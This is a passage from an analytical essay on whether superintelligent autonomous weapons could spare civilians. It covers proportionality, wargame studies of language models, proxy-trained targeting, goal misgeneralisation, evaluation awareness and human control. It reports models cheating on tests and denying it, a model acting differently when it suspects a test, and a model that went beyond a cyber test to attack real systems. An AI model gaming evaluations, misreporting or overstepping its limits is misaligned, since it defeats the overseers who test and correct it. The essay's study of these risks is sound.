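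But Winter's method still depends on whose lives count and how much. Suppose destroying the launcher would save five civilians and ten of the army's own soldiers. If a soldier's life counts the same as a civilian's, V is 15 and the army should strike now. If it counts half as much, V is 10 and the army should wait. Forecasting can't determine which weight is right. The method is also hard to apply to gains that save lives only indirectly, such as capturing a hill that might shorten the war.

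Heller agrees with the critics that it isn't always possible to put both sides into numbers, but he replies that human soldiers face the same problem and there is no reason to think they solve it better. He notes that many military lawyers doubt that soldiers can really apply the test. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines are uniquely bad at proportionality, but it doesn't help anyone who expects a machine to find the one correct amount of force. If people can't compare the two sides in close cases because no common scale exists, greater intelligence won't supply one.

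### What would a reasonable commander do?

Another objection is that the law requires a judgement rather than a number. Amoroso and colleagues, whom Heller quotes, say proportionality relies on open-textured standards such as the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". The test is roughly whether a competent commander, acting in good faith on the information available at the time, could have expected the civilian harm not to be excessive.

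The test leaves room for disagreement. A committee at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted it in 2000, when it reviewed NATO's bombing campaign, and accepted that commanders with different training and combat experience would not always agree in close cases. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who served in military operations, similarly acknowledges that how people strike the balance "inevitably reflects their perspective".

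Advocates of machines can reply that a standard for good judgement doesn't have to specify who does the judging. An army could show 200 past cases to 20 experienced commanders and train a machine to predict their verdicts. If 19 of the 20 would refuse an attack, the machine should refuse it too. A tired lieutenant with this machine would probably make fewer unreasonable decisions than one without it.

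In close cases, though, the commanders might split ten to ten. Both decisions could then be reasonable, and the machine would learn only that commanders disagree. None of the commanders lives next to the launcher, so they might all undervalue the people who do, and a machine that copied them perfectly would do the same.

Better predictions would also change what counts as reasonable. A commander can reasonably order an attack if he does not know that a school bus is due, but not if he has just seen a machine's prediction that the bus will pass in four minutes and the target will still be there in ten. The same attack could therefore be lawful for an army without such a machine but unlawful for an army with one.

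### The law sets a limit, not a goal

Proportionality forbids some attacks but never requires one, so the word "optimal" is misleading if it suggests that attackers must maximise something. In the launcher example, a commander might lawfully choose either option, and could always choose neither. If the target were a single sentry, both options would probably be unlawful, however the machine ranked them.

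A machine that maximised military value minus civilian deaths would behave very differently. Suppose V is 12 and the only option is to strike now. Each attack then has a net value of 0.9 × 12 − 4, or 6.8 lives. Since this is more than zero, the machine would attack every such launcher it could find. A hundred attacks would kill about 400 civilians. A human commander with the same information could decide that ten attacks were enough, or that the army should negotiate, without breaking any rule.

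The duty to take precautions does require attackers to minimise the danger to civilians in some cases. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, for instance, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If both options in the example had a 90 per cent chance of success, the army would have to wait. In fact, waiting cuts the chance of success by a third, and lawyers could disagree about whether the army must accept that.

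The law is clearest when two options are equally effective and one is less harmful, so a machine can choose between them without putting a value on lives. A machine could rule out plainly excessive attacks and choose the least harmful of the equally effective options. That would be useful, but it isn't the same as calculating the right amount of force in every case.

### What language models do when they choose force

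Researchers have tested what language models choose when nobody gives them a value for V, and the first results were discouraging. In a 2024 wargame, five models each played eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict. None of the models de-escalated over the course of a simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Another 2024 study found that models could be more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

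In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast their opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously. The table shows the share of appearances in which each model reached a given level of violence.

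| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs careful reading because the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Each model also appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so each appearance changes a percentage by about seven points.

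The models' failure to make concessions is harder to explain by chance. The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Time pressure also seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Weapons often have to act quickly, so their makers would need to test them with and without time pressure.

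Models look more restrained when they give advice on a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but using it in less than 2 per cent. Payne's models had to respond to an opponent who could exploit their restraint, which may explain much of the difference.

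Neither study told the models to keep civilian deaths low. Drinkall's simulations of air war come closer to the question of proportionality. Six countries, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions each on 14 turns. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station that serves both the army and the public, a casualty value averaged from three past attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have been responding to higher stakes, or the earlier violence may have made them more likely to choose deadlier strikes. The casualty values are rough because each rests on so few attacks, but the trend is what one would fear from a machine without a fixed limit.

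### Would a machine at least be consistent?

A more modest claim is that people should choose the values and a machine should apply them. Human decisions vary with fatigue, anger and who is on duty. On Monday one officer may accept four expected deaths to destroy a launcher, and on Tuesday another may refuse two. If a government set V at 10, a machine could apply that value on both days.

Current language models don't answer questions about force consistently by themselves. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, gave five identical answers on 72 per cent of the prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

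The answers also changed with the country the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different policies. In one sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Other influences have less to do with strategy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. Some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, a pattern that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates.

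Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these results, so the results don't show that machines are less consistent than people. They also ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. An army could avoid much of the problem by using the models only for forecasts and having simple software apply a value that people had set. Given the same forecasts, that software would always make the same choice.

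Its mistakes would be equally consistent. Suppose a government sets V at 20 when its citizens, on reflection, would have chosen 10. In 1,000 cases like the launcher example, the software would always strike now instead of waiting. It would destroy about 300 more launchers and kill about 3,500 more civilians than if V were 10. Human commanders who split evenly between striking and waiting would kill about 1,750 more civilians than if they had all followed the citizens' value. But the government could correct the software by changing one number, if somebody noticed the mistake.

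## Would the machine use its ability to spare civilians, and how could anyone check?

A machine that recognises civilians perfectly could use that ability to avoid them or to attack them. Suppose its software estimates the chance that each person in view is a civilian. One line of code could restrict its attacks to people for whom that chance is below 1 per cent, or to people for whom it is above 99 per cent. Both versions would get the same score on a recognition test, because the test measures only the estimates. The argument for superintelligence therefore depends on the unstated premise that the machine's aims are right.

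### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at forecasting, planning and finding ways to get what one wants. A commander who learns that refugees will cross a bridge at noon can use this fact to protect them or to kill them, and learning it won't change which he prefers.

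Some philosophers disagree because they think there are moral truths that nobody could fully understand without wanting to act on them. A superintelligence would presumably understand morality better than people do, so on this view it might come to care about civilians whatever its makers wanted. Bostrom replied that other desires could outweigh the moral one, and that a machine might plan very well without understanding moral truths in the way that would motivate it. His reply has some historical support, since eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. But a critic can answer that these men were nowhere near superintelligent and understood morality very badly.

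Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that a machine with truly general intelligence could also think about whether its goals were worth having. Such a weapon might question an order to attack a village. But it would still need a standard to judge the order by, and if it used its existing goals, it would usually keep those goals.

A more practical objection is that Bostrom's thesis is about which goals are possible rather than likely, and engineers don't pick goals at random. They train language models on human writing and then train them to refuse illegal requests, and most of the models that Mavi and colleagues tested refused requests that plainly broke the law of war. The thesis therefore gives no reason to expect a superintelligent weapon to have killing civilians as a goal. It does mean that an army couldn't infer good goals from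 great ability and would need separate evidence of them.

### A user who wants civilians dead

The machine's goal could be wrong simply because the people in charge chose a bad one. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, identity cards stated each person's ethnic group. Militiamen at roadblocks checked the cards to find Tutsi to kill, so a better way of identifying people would have helped the killers.

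Large massacres require many people to take part, and some refuse. At My Lai in March 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. A weapon that obeyed every order would remove this obstacle to a massacre.

A weapon built to refuse unlawful orders would protect civilians mainly against rogue officers and thieves, and much less against its owner. If it refused reliably, it would be a stronger obstacle to such orders than most soldiers are. But whoever controls the software can retrain it, and a government planning a massacre would have a strong reason to do so.

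### Training on a stand-in

An army that wants to spare civilians can still give a machine the wrong aim. Developers train and judge software on things they can measure. They can easily count the targets a system finds in a day, but finding out how many civilians it spared may take months of investigation.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees this problem in the war against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that armies use targeting systems mainly for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". He adds that the people who review the results have very little time, and that one design flaw can have outsized effects because the software combines so much of the intelligence. Feldstein was describing how commanders use these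 systems, and he did not say that developers had trained Maven to maximise the number of targets. But a commander who judges a system by how many targets it produces each day will tend to ask for versions that produce more.

The invented figures below show what could happen if developers did train on such a count. The machine gets one point for every target that human reviewers approve. It can work carefully, work fast, or work fast and propose only targets that look convincing at a glance.

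| | Careful | Fast | Fast and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed in a day | 52 | 400 | 400 |
| Unlawful targets among them | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Unlawful targets that reviewers reject | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Unlawful targets attacked | 1 | 40 | 75 |
| Score | 51 | 360 | 395 |
| Score with 10 points off per rejection | 41 | −40 | 345 |

Training on the simple score would favour speed. Adding a penalty for rejected targets makes the fast machine score lower than the careful one, but the convincing machine still scores highest by a wide margin, and it attacks more unlawful targets than any other. Both scores reward the machine for satisfying the reviewers. A larger penalty would help only if the reviewers could tell which targets were unlawful.

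Current models do exploit weaknesses in how people score them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Newer models may cheat less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short study that its author calls very tentative, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on tasks designed to tempt it, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. In some of those runs, the numbers Fable 5.2 gave for its solution differed slightly from those in its code. These were computing tasks, so the results don't show that a model would pad a target list, but a machine scored on approvals would have a similar incentive to cheat.

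A stand-in can also become more dangerous as a war goes on. In July 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A machine scored on new targets would get no credit for reporting that none were left, and could raise its score by accepting weaker evidence.

Feldstein thinks leaders also treated the number of strikes as a stand-in for victory. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month, but the war was still going on nearly nine months after it began. In this war, at least, faster attacks did not save civilians by ending the fighting quickly.

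Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst, told the same magazine that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. That is fairly hopeful, because it means buyers could get safer tools by asking for them and judging suppliers on the results.

### A goal nobody chose

A machine can also learn a goal that nobody intended, even when it is rewarded for the right thing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the far right, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, which during training had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

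A targeting machine could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developers train it in simulations and take off points for every civilian it kills. Because the simulation counts every death, the machine might learn to avoid only deaths that will be counted. In a real war, where many deaths go uncounted, it would behave very differently from a machine that had learned to spare civilians.

A recent accident is better evidence that a machine can know about harm and cause it anyway. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve data. The testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking and given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment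 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people used. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

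The model therefore had the relevant knowledge, or could produce it on request, and often did not act on it. The parallel with war is imperfect because nobody had trained Mythos 5 to protect bystanders while it hacked, whereas a responsible army would train a weapon to protect them. It is also unclear whether the model had learned a bad goal or was too focused on its task. A weapon's developers would still have to rule out both.

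An unintended goal could also make a weapon refuse to fight. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, a speculative essay published by the US Marine Corps University, Zweibelson (2023) notes that today's cruise missiles can't decide to study poetry or join an anti-war protest, but expects that weapons some decades from now could. A missile that refused to strike would spare civilians in the target area, but an army that relied on it to stop an attack might lose a city.

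### Three thousand trials without a mistake

How much testing would it take to trust such a machine? Suppose that an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that no more than one in 1,000 of the machine's attacks is wrong. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the machine would have a 0.999 chance of getting each trial right. Its chance of getting *n* independent trials right in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 1,000 trials this chance is still 37 per cent, so a clean record of that length would prove little. The testers need enough trials to bring it down to 5 per cent:

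0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a wrong attack rule out error rates above about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Testers therefore need about 3,000 such trials to rule out error rates above 1 in 1,000. If the machine makes one mistake, they need about 4,740 trials in total for the same confidence, and if it makes two, about 6,300.

Even a machine that passed could do a lot of damage. If one attack in 1,000 were wrong, the 13,000 strikes of the first month in Iran would have included about 13 wrong ones. A bad machine could also pass by luck. If ten companies each submitted a machine that was wrong on average once in 1,000 attacks, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them would make no mistakes in 3,000 trials.

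Three thousand trials would be easy to arrange for a car's brakes. War rarely supplies trials of the kind that this calculation assumes.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent, but attacks in a war often share a source of error. Suppose 3,000 attacks fall into 30 groups of 100, each group relying on one intelligence file. If a file is out of date, all 100 attacks are wrong, and otherwise all 100 are correct. The army then has the equivalent of 30 trials, and a clean record rules out only error rates above 9.5 per cent.

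The trials must also resemble the machine's future use. Maven's accuracy in Afghanistan was a poor guide to its accuracy in the Philippines, and an enemy who learns how a machine works will stop behaving as he did in the trials. Software changes, such as those to Maven after Minab, also make a clean record for the old version weaker evidence about the new one.

Finally, somebody has to know the right answer for every trial, and many mistaken killings never come to light. Suppose a machine makes ten wrong attacks in 3,000, more than three times the permitted rate, and investigators have a one in five chance of discovering each mistake. There is an 11 per cent chance that they discover none and the machine's record looks perfect.

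Simulations can supply millions of trials with known answers. They are useful for finding faults, but they may differ from the real world in ways the designers did not think of, and the machine may detect the difference.

### When the machine recognises the test

Language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

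A model may suspect a test without being sure of it, and may still behave as normal. Anthropic therefore also looks inside its models for signs that awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the test results make the model look better than it is, worse than it is or about right.

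*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models behave better or worse when they believe they are being tested. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, its rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 would therefore look much more honest in an obvious test than in ordinary use. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use and found that all six of their models did worse in the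 tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and whether its results rose or fell depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

So a test can make a machine look better or worse than it is, depending on what the machine thinks the testers want. For a weapon, the danger is that it looks better. Suppose that a machine spares civilians whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 96 per cent of its 3,000 trials. The army can learn about its conduct in war only from the other 120. If all 120 go well, the army can rule out an error rate above about 2.5 per cent, a limit 25 times higher than the standard it set. Running more of the same trials would help only slowly, because the machine would recognise 24 out of every 25.

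A superintelligence would probably be better than any current model at telling a mock battle from a real one, so a clean test record would be weaker evidence of its aims. A simple weapon like the Harpy drone, which only looks for radar signals, is easier to trust in this respect because it can't recognise a test.

A weapon might also make the opposite mistake, taking a real town for an exercise and attacking people it would otherwise have spared. In its reasoning about the July incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning indicates that it thought nobody was real.

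Testers could try to find out by reading the model's written reasoning, but this method is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

### Recording advice without following it

To avoid relying on artificial tests, evaluators could let the machine watch a real war without acting. It would receive the same video and intelligence as the human staff and record whether it would attack, but nobody would see its choice until the humans had made theirs. Investigators would later find out who the people in view had been. They should not know what the machine had chosen, so that this could not influence their findings.

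| Machine's advice | Human decision | What an investigation could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | Whether both made the same mistake |
| Hold fire | Attack | Whether following the machine would have saved civilians |
| Attack | Hold fire | Whether following the machine would have killed civilians |
| Hold fire | Hold fire | Whether both missed a fighter |

Cases in which people held fire are especially valuable because armies have rarely recorded them. They may also be easier to investigate, since the potential targets are probably still alive. A machine's advice from the hours before the Kabul strike on Zemari Ahmadi would have been easy to grade once reporters had established who he was.

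Investigations are slow, so an army could probably investigate only a sample of decisions. It should choose the sample at random, because complaints and news reports lead investigators mostly to the cases that went badly. If the machine gave advice on 3,000 decisions and investigators thoroughly examined 300 of them and found no wrong advice to attack, the army could rule out an error rate above about 1 per cent. That would be far from showing a rate as low as one in 1,000, but it would be much better evidence than anybody has published about a targeting system so far.

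This method wouldn't test the machine against enemies trying to deceive it, because they have no reason to deceive a machine that isn't attacking anyone. The records also wouldn't show whether commanders would order more strikes once they had the machine, as they did in Somalia after Maven arrived. A capable machine might also work out that nobody was following its advice, though it would have fewer clues than in a mock battle because everything it saw would be real.

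### Who counts the dead?

All of this depends on somebody investigating what happened. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilians often died because nobody challenged a false assumption, and AI that copied existing military tasks could make the same error faster.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) says Britain's duties to civilians are "not treated as aspirational or discretionary". It summarises an independent study that the ministry will not publish in full. But according to Airwars, that independent study found that adequate British systems to track, investigate and respond to civilian harm do not exist, have fallen into disuse, or could not cope with a modern or larger war. For years the ministry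 acknowledged only one civilian death from the thousands of bombs and missiles it had used against Islamic State.

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, lists concerns about Britain's plans for such targeting, including the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. A country that doesn't know how many civilians its current weapons kill couldn't show that autonomous ones killed fewer.

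The United States publishes more, but its assessments leave out AI's role. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab.

Outside groups such as Airwars can count deaths that armies miss. But they often can't find out which weapon caused a death, what its operators saw or what the software recommended, because the armed forces hold those records. An army could deposit its targeting logs with an independent body soon after each attack, before anyone knew which logs would be embarrassing. That body could then match the logs with the deaths outsiders had recorded, and keep secret anything an enemy could use.

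### A fair contest with human teams

Testers have to give a machine and people the same task to find out whether the machine is better. A realistic trial could use a mock town full of actors. The testers would secretly assign each actor a role, such as fighter, farmer or wounded soldier, so they would know the right answers. Another team would play the enemy and try to fool both the machine and the people.

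The human team and the machine should have the same cameras, the same intelligence and the same time to decide. Otherwise a machine with ten drones might beat soldiers with one simply because it had more drones. The organisers could give some human teams extra drones or software that warns of unexpected civilians. This would answer Enemark's objection that advocates ignore how much people could improve. Some of the teams should be tired, and some of the machine's sensors should be dirty or broken.

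The organisers should count the civilians and fighters each side hits, the errors it makes and the attacks it orders. They should also include scenes in which a machine with the wrong aim would reveal that aim by how it acts. For instance, a scene could let the machine raise its count of targets by attacking people whose role is unclear, and give it no sign that anyone would investigate.

The number of scenes needed depends on the size of the difference. If human teams are wrong 10 per cent of the time and the machine 5 per cent, each side needs about 430 independent scenes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, each side needs about 4,700. Testing is therefore practical for large differences but may not be for small ones between two very good performers.

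Tests in a mock town can't show how many people a machine would kill over a whole campaign. For software that only recommends targets, an army could get a better estimate by randomly choosing districts where its staff would use the software and others where they would work without it, then swapping the districts after three months. Independent investigators would count all civilian deaths in both groups, so extra strikes would count against the software even if each one was more accurate. Both groups would follow the same rules of engagement, so the trial could separate the software's effect from that of looser rules, which the Somali figures couldn't do for Maven.

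## If the machine were better, would human control be pointless?

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons require some form of meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and power to direct and stop the use of force. Supporters often argue that people would catch the machine's mistakes. A superintelligence that chose targets better than any officer would weaken this argument, because an officer who overruled it would usually be wrong and could cause more deaths, including civilian ones.

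The objection to human control takes three forms. A reviewer who judges worse than the machine adds errors, one who thinks more slowly cannot keep up, and one who cannot follow its reasoning can only rubber-stamp its proposals. All three concern a person who approves or rejects individual attacks, which is only one kind of control.

### A reviewer who judges worse than the machine

Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 attacks and a human reviewer checks each one. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong proposals but also blocks 5 per cent of the right ones. The table compares a machine that makes 100 wrong proposals with a better one that makes only one.

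| | 100 wrong proposals | 1 wrong proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Wrong attacks prevented | 60 | 0.6 |
| Right attacks blocked | 495 | about 500 |
| Right attacks blocked for each wrong one prevented | about 8 | about 830 |

The reviewer is equally skilled with both machines, but the better machine makes almost no wrong attacks for the reviewer to catch. Reviewing the worse machine's decisions is worthwhile if a wrong attack does more than about 8 times as much harm as blocking a right one. For the better machine, the threshold is about 830 times.

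The harm done by wrongly blocking an attack varies a lot. If an enemy lorry escapes for a day, the delay may do little harm. But if each blocked attack would have destroyed a rocket launcher that goes on to kill five people, blocking 500 such attacks leads to 2,500 deaths.

The reviewer would probably not keep catching 60 per cent of the errors either. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer who sees one wrong proposal in 10,000 might miss an even larger share. The errors a very good machine still makes are also likely to be the hard ones.

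Experiments on people working with AI support this form of the objection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one trial from the same year, doctors scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases with GPT-4's help and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

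A human reviewer might still have information that the machine lacks, for example that harvesters are sleeping on a certain mountainside. But a machine that reasoned better than the reviewer could make better use of that information, so the reviewer should usually give it to the machine instead of overruling the machine.

### A reviewer who thinks too slowly

Reviewing 10,000 proposed attacks at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, which an army could complete in an eight-hour day with about 210 reviewers. But more reviewers don't help when a single decision has to be made in seconds. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 25 kilometres in about 37 seconds, and a ship's crew may need most of that time to understand the alarm. Some navies therefore already let defensive guns fire automatically once a person has switched them to that mode.

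Most of the mistaken attacks described earlier were not that urgent. The school in Minab had been on the wrong list for years, and analysts watched Zemari Ahmadi's car for hours. Although the need for speed is a good reason to automate missile defence, it is a poor reason to skip checks on a building when the attack can wait a day.

An enemy with fast machines could make more decisions urgent. If its launchers fire and move within two minutes, an army that takes ten minutes to approve an attack will always strike too late. Its commanders would then have to give up either such targets or the approval of each attack.

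### A reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. If a machine searches a million photographs and finds one of soldiers carrying rockets into a warehouse, a reviewer can look at that photograph without understanding the search. But if the machine picks a target from thousands of tiny differences in how people use their phones, the reviewer sees only a confidence score of 99.9 per cent. The reviewer's approval then adds nothing, as with the officer in Gaza who described himself as a stamp of approval.

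An army could allow only attacks for which the machine supplies evidence that a person can check. If the machine correctly identifies 1,000 targets but can supply such evidence for only 700, the army gives up attacks on the other 300 so that a person can check every attack it makes. Even that check would be weak against a machine with the wrong aims, since it could choose the evidence most likely to persuade the reviewer.

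### When one fault makes a thousand attacks wrong

In the reviewer example, each wrong proposal is a separate error. Suppose instead that the 10,000 proposals come in ten batches of 1,000, and each batch relies on one intelligence file. One file lists a refugee camp as a barracks, so all 1,000 proposals in that batch are wrong.

If reviewers have recent photographs that the machine did not use, they catch 60 per cent of these proposals, and 400 wrong attacks go ahead. But the rejection rate also indicates that something is wrong with the whole batch, because reviewers reject about 12 proposals in 20 instead of the usual one in 20.

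The army could use this pattern without reviewing every proposal. Before each batch, its staff could check 20 proposals chosen at random and halt the batch if they would reject six or more. If their mistakes are independent, this rule stops a faulty batch 99.8 per cent of the time and halts a good one about once in 3,000 batches. The staff would check 200 proposals instead of 10,000. They would almost never block a correct attack, because they would overrule the machine only by halting a whole batch.

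People who are much worse than the machine at judging a single attack can still be very good at noticing that a batch has gone wrong, because 12 rejections out of 20 are strong evidence even if one rejection is weak evidence. This fails if something misleads all the reviewers at once, such as a new kind of camouflage that makes every real barracks look like a camp.

Human review also fails if the reviewers have only the machine's own file, because if the file identifies a refugee shelter as barracks, they will see barracks too. News of the first attacks may be the only remaining warning. Suppose the machine plans 1,000 attacks. If it carries out 100 an hour and reports of dead refugees arrive after two hours, a halt can still prevent 800. If it launches all 1,000 in a minute, a halt prevents none. An army that wants to be able to stop its machine therefore has to limit how fast the machine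 attacks.

A superintelligence would probably find most bad files by itself. Human power to stop it is most valuable against faults that also affect the machine's own checks, such as a hacked sensor network or wrong aims, so the off switch must be beyond the machine's control.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, noticed this kind of fault in September 1983, when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. He could not interpret satellite data better than the computers, but he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. One good guess does not prove that people are reliable, and the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado trusted their system under similar pressure.

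### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Human checks help only if people are willing to disagree with the machine. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often aren't.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some of the students also had a computer that told them when to respond. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the computer failed to alert them to an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without a computer. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

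Professional training did not prevent the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. A warning message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down, though pilots had said beforehand that a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none.

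Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They flashed a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one of them again without its mark. Participants had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

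People's knowledge of AI affects how much they defer to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Skitka and her colleagues also found that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their accuracy. An army could apply both findings by training reviewers and grading their decisions. It could also hide the machine's recommendation until a reviewer had recorded an opinion.

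The machines in most of these experiments were wrong much more often than a superintelligence would be. Deferring to a machine that is wrong once in 10,000 cases is usually the right choice. So the experiments are a reason not to rely on individual approvals, but not evidence that people choose targets better than machines.

### Control without approving every attack

People can control a weapon at several stages, and the machine's accuracy matters less at some of them than at others.

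| Form of control | What people decide | Effect of a more accurate machine |
|---|---|---|
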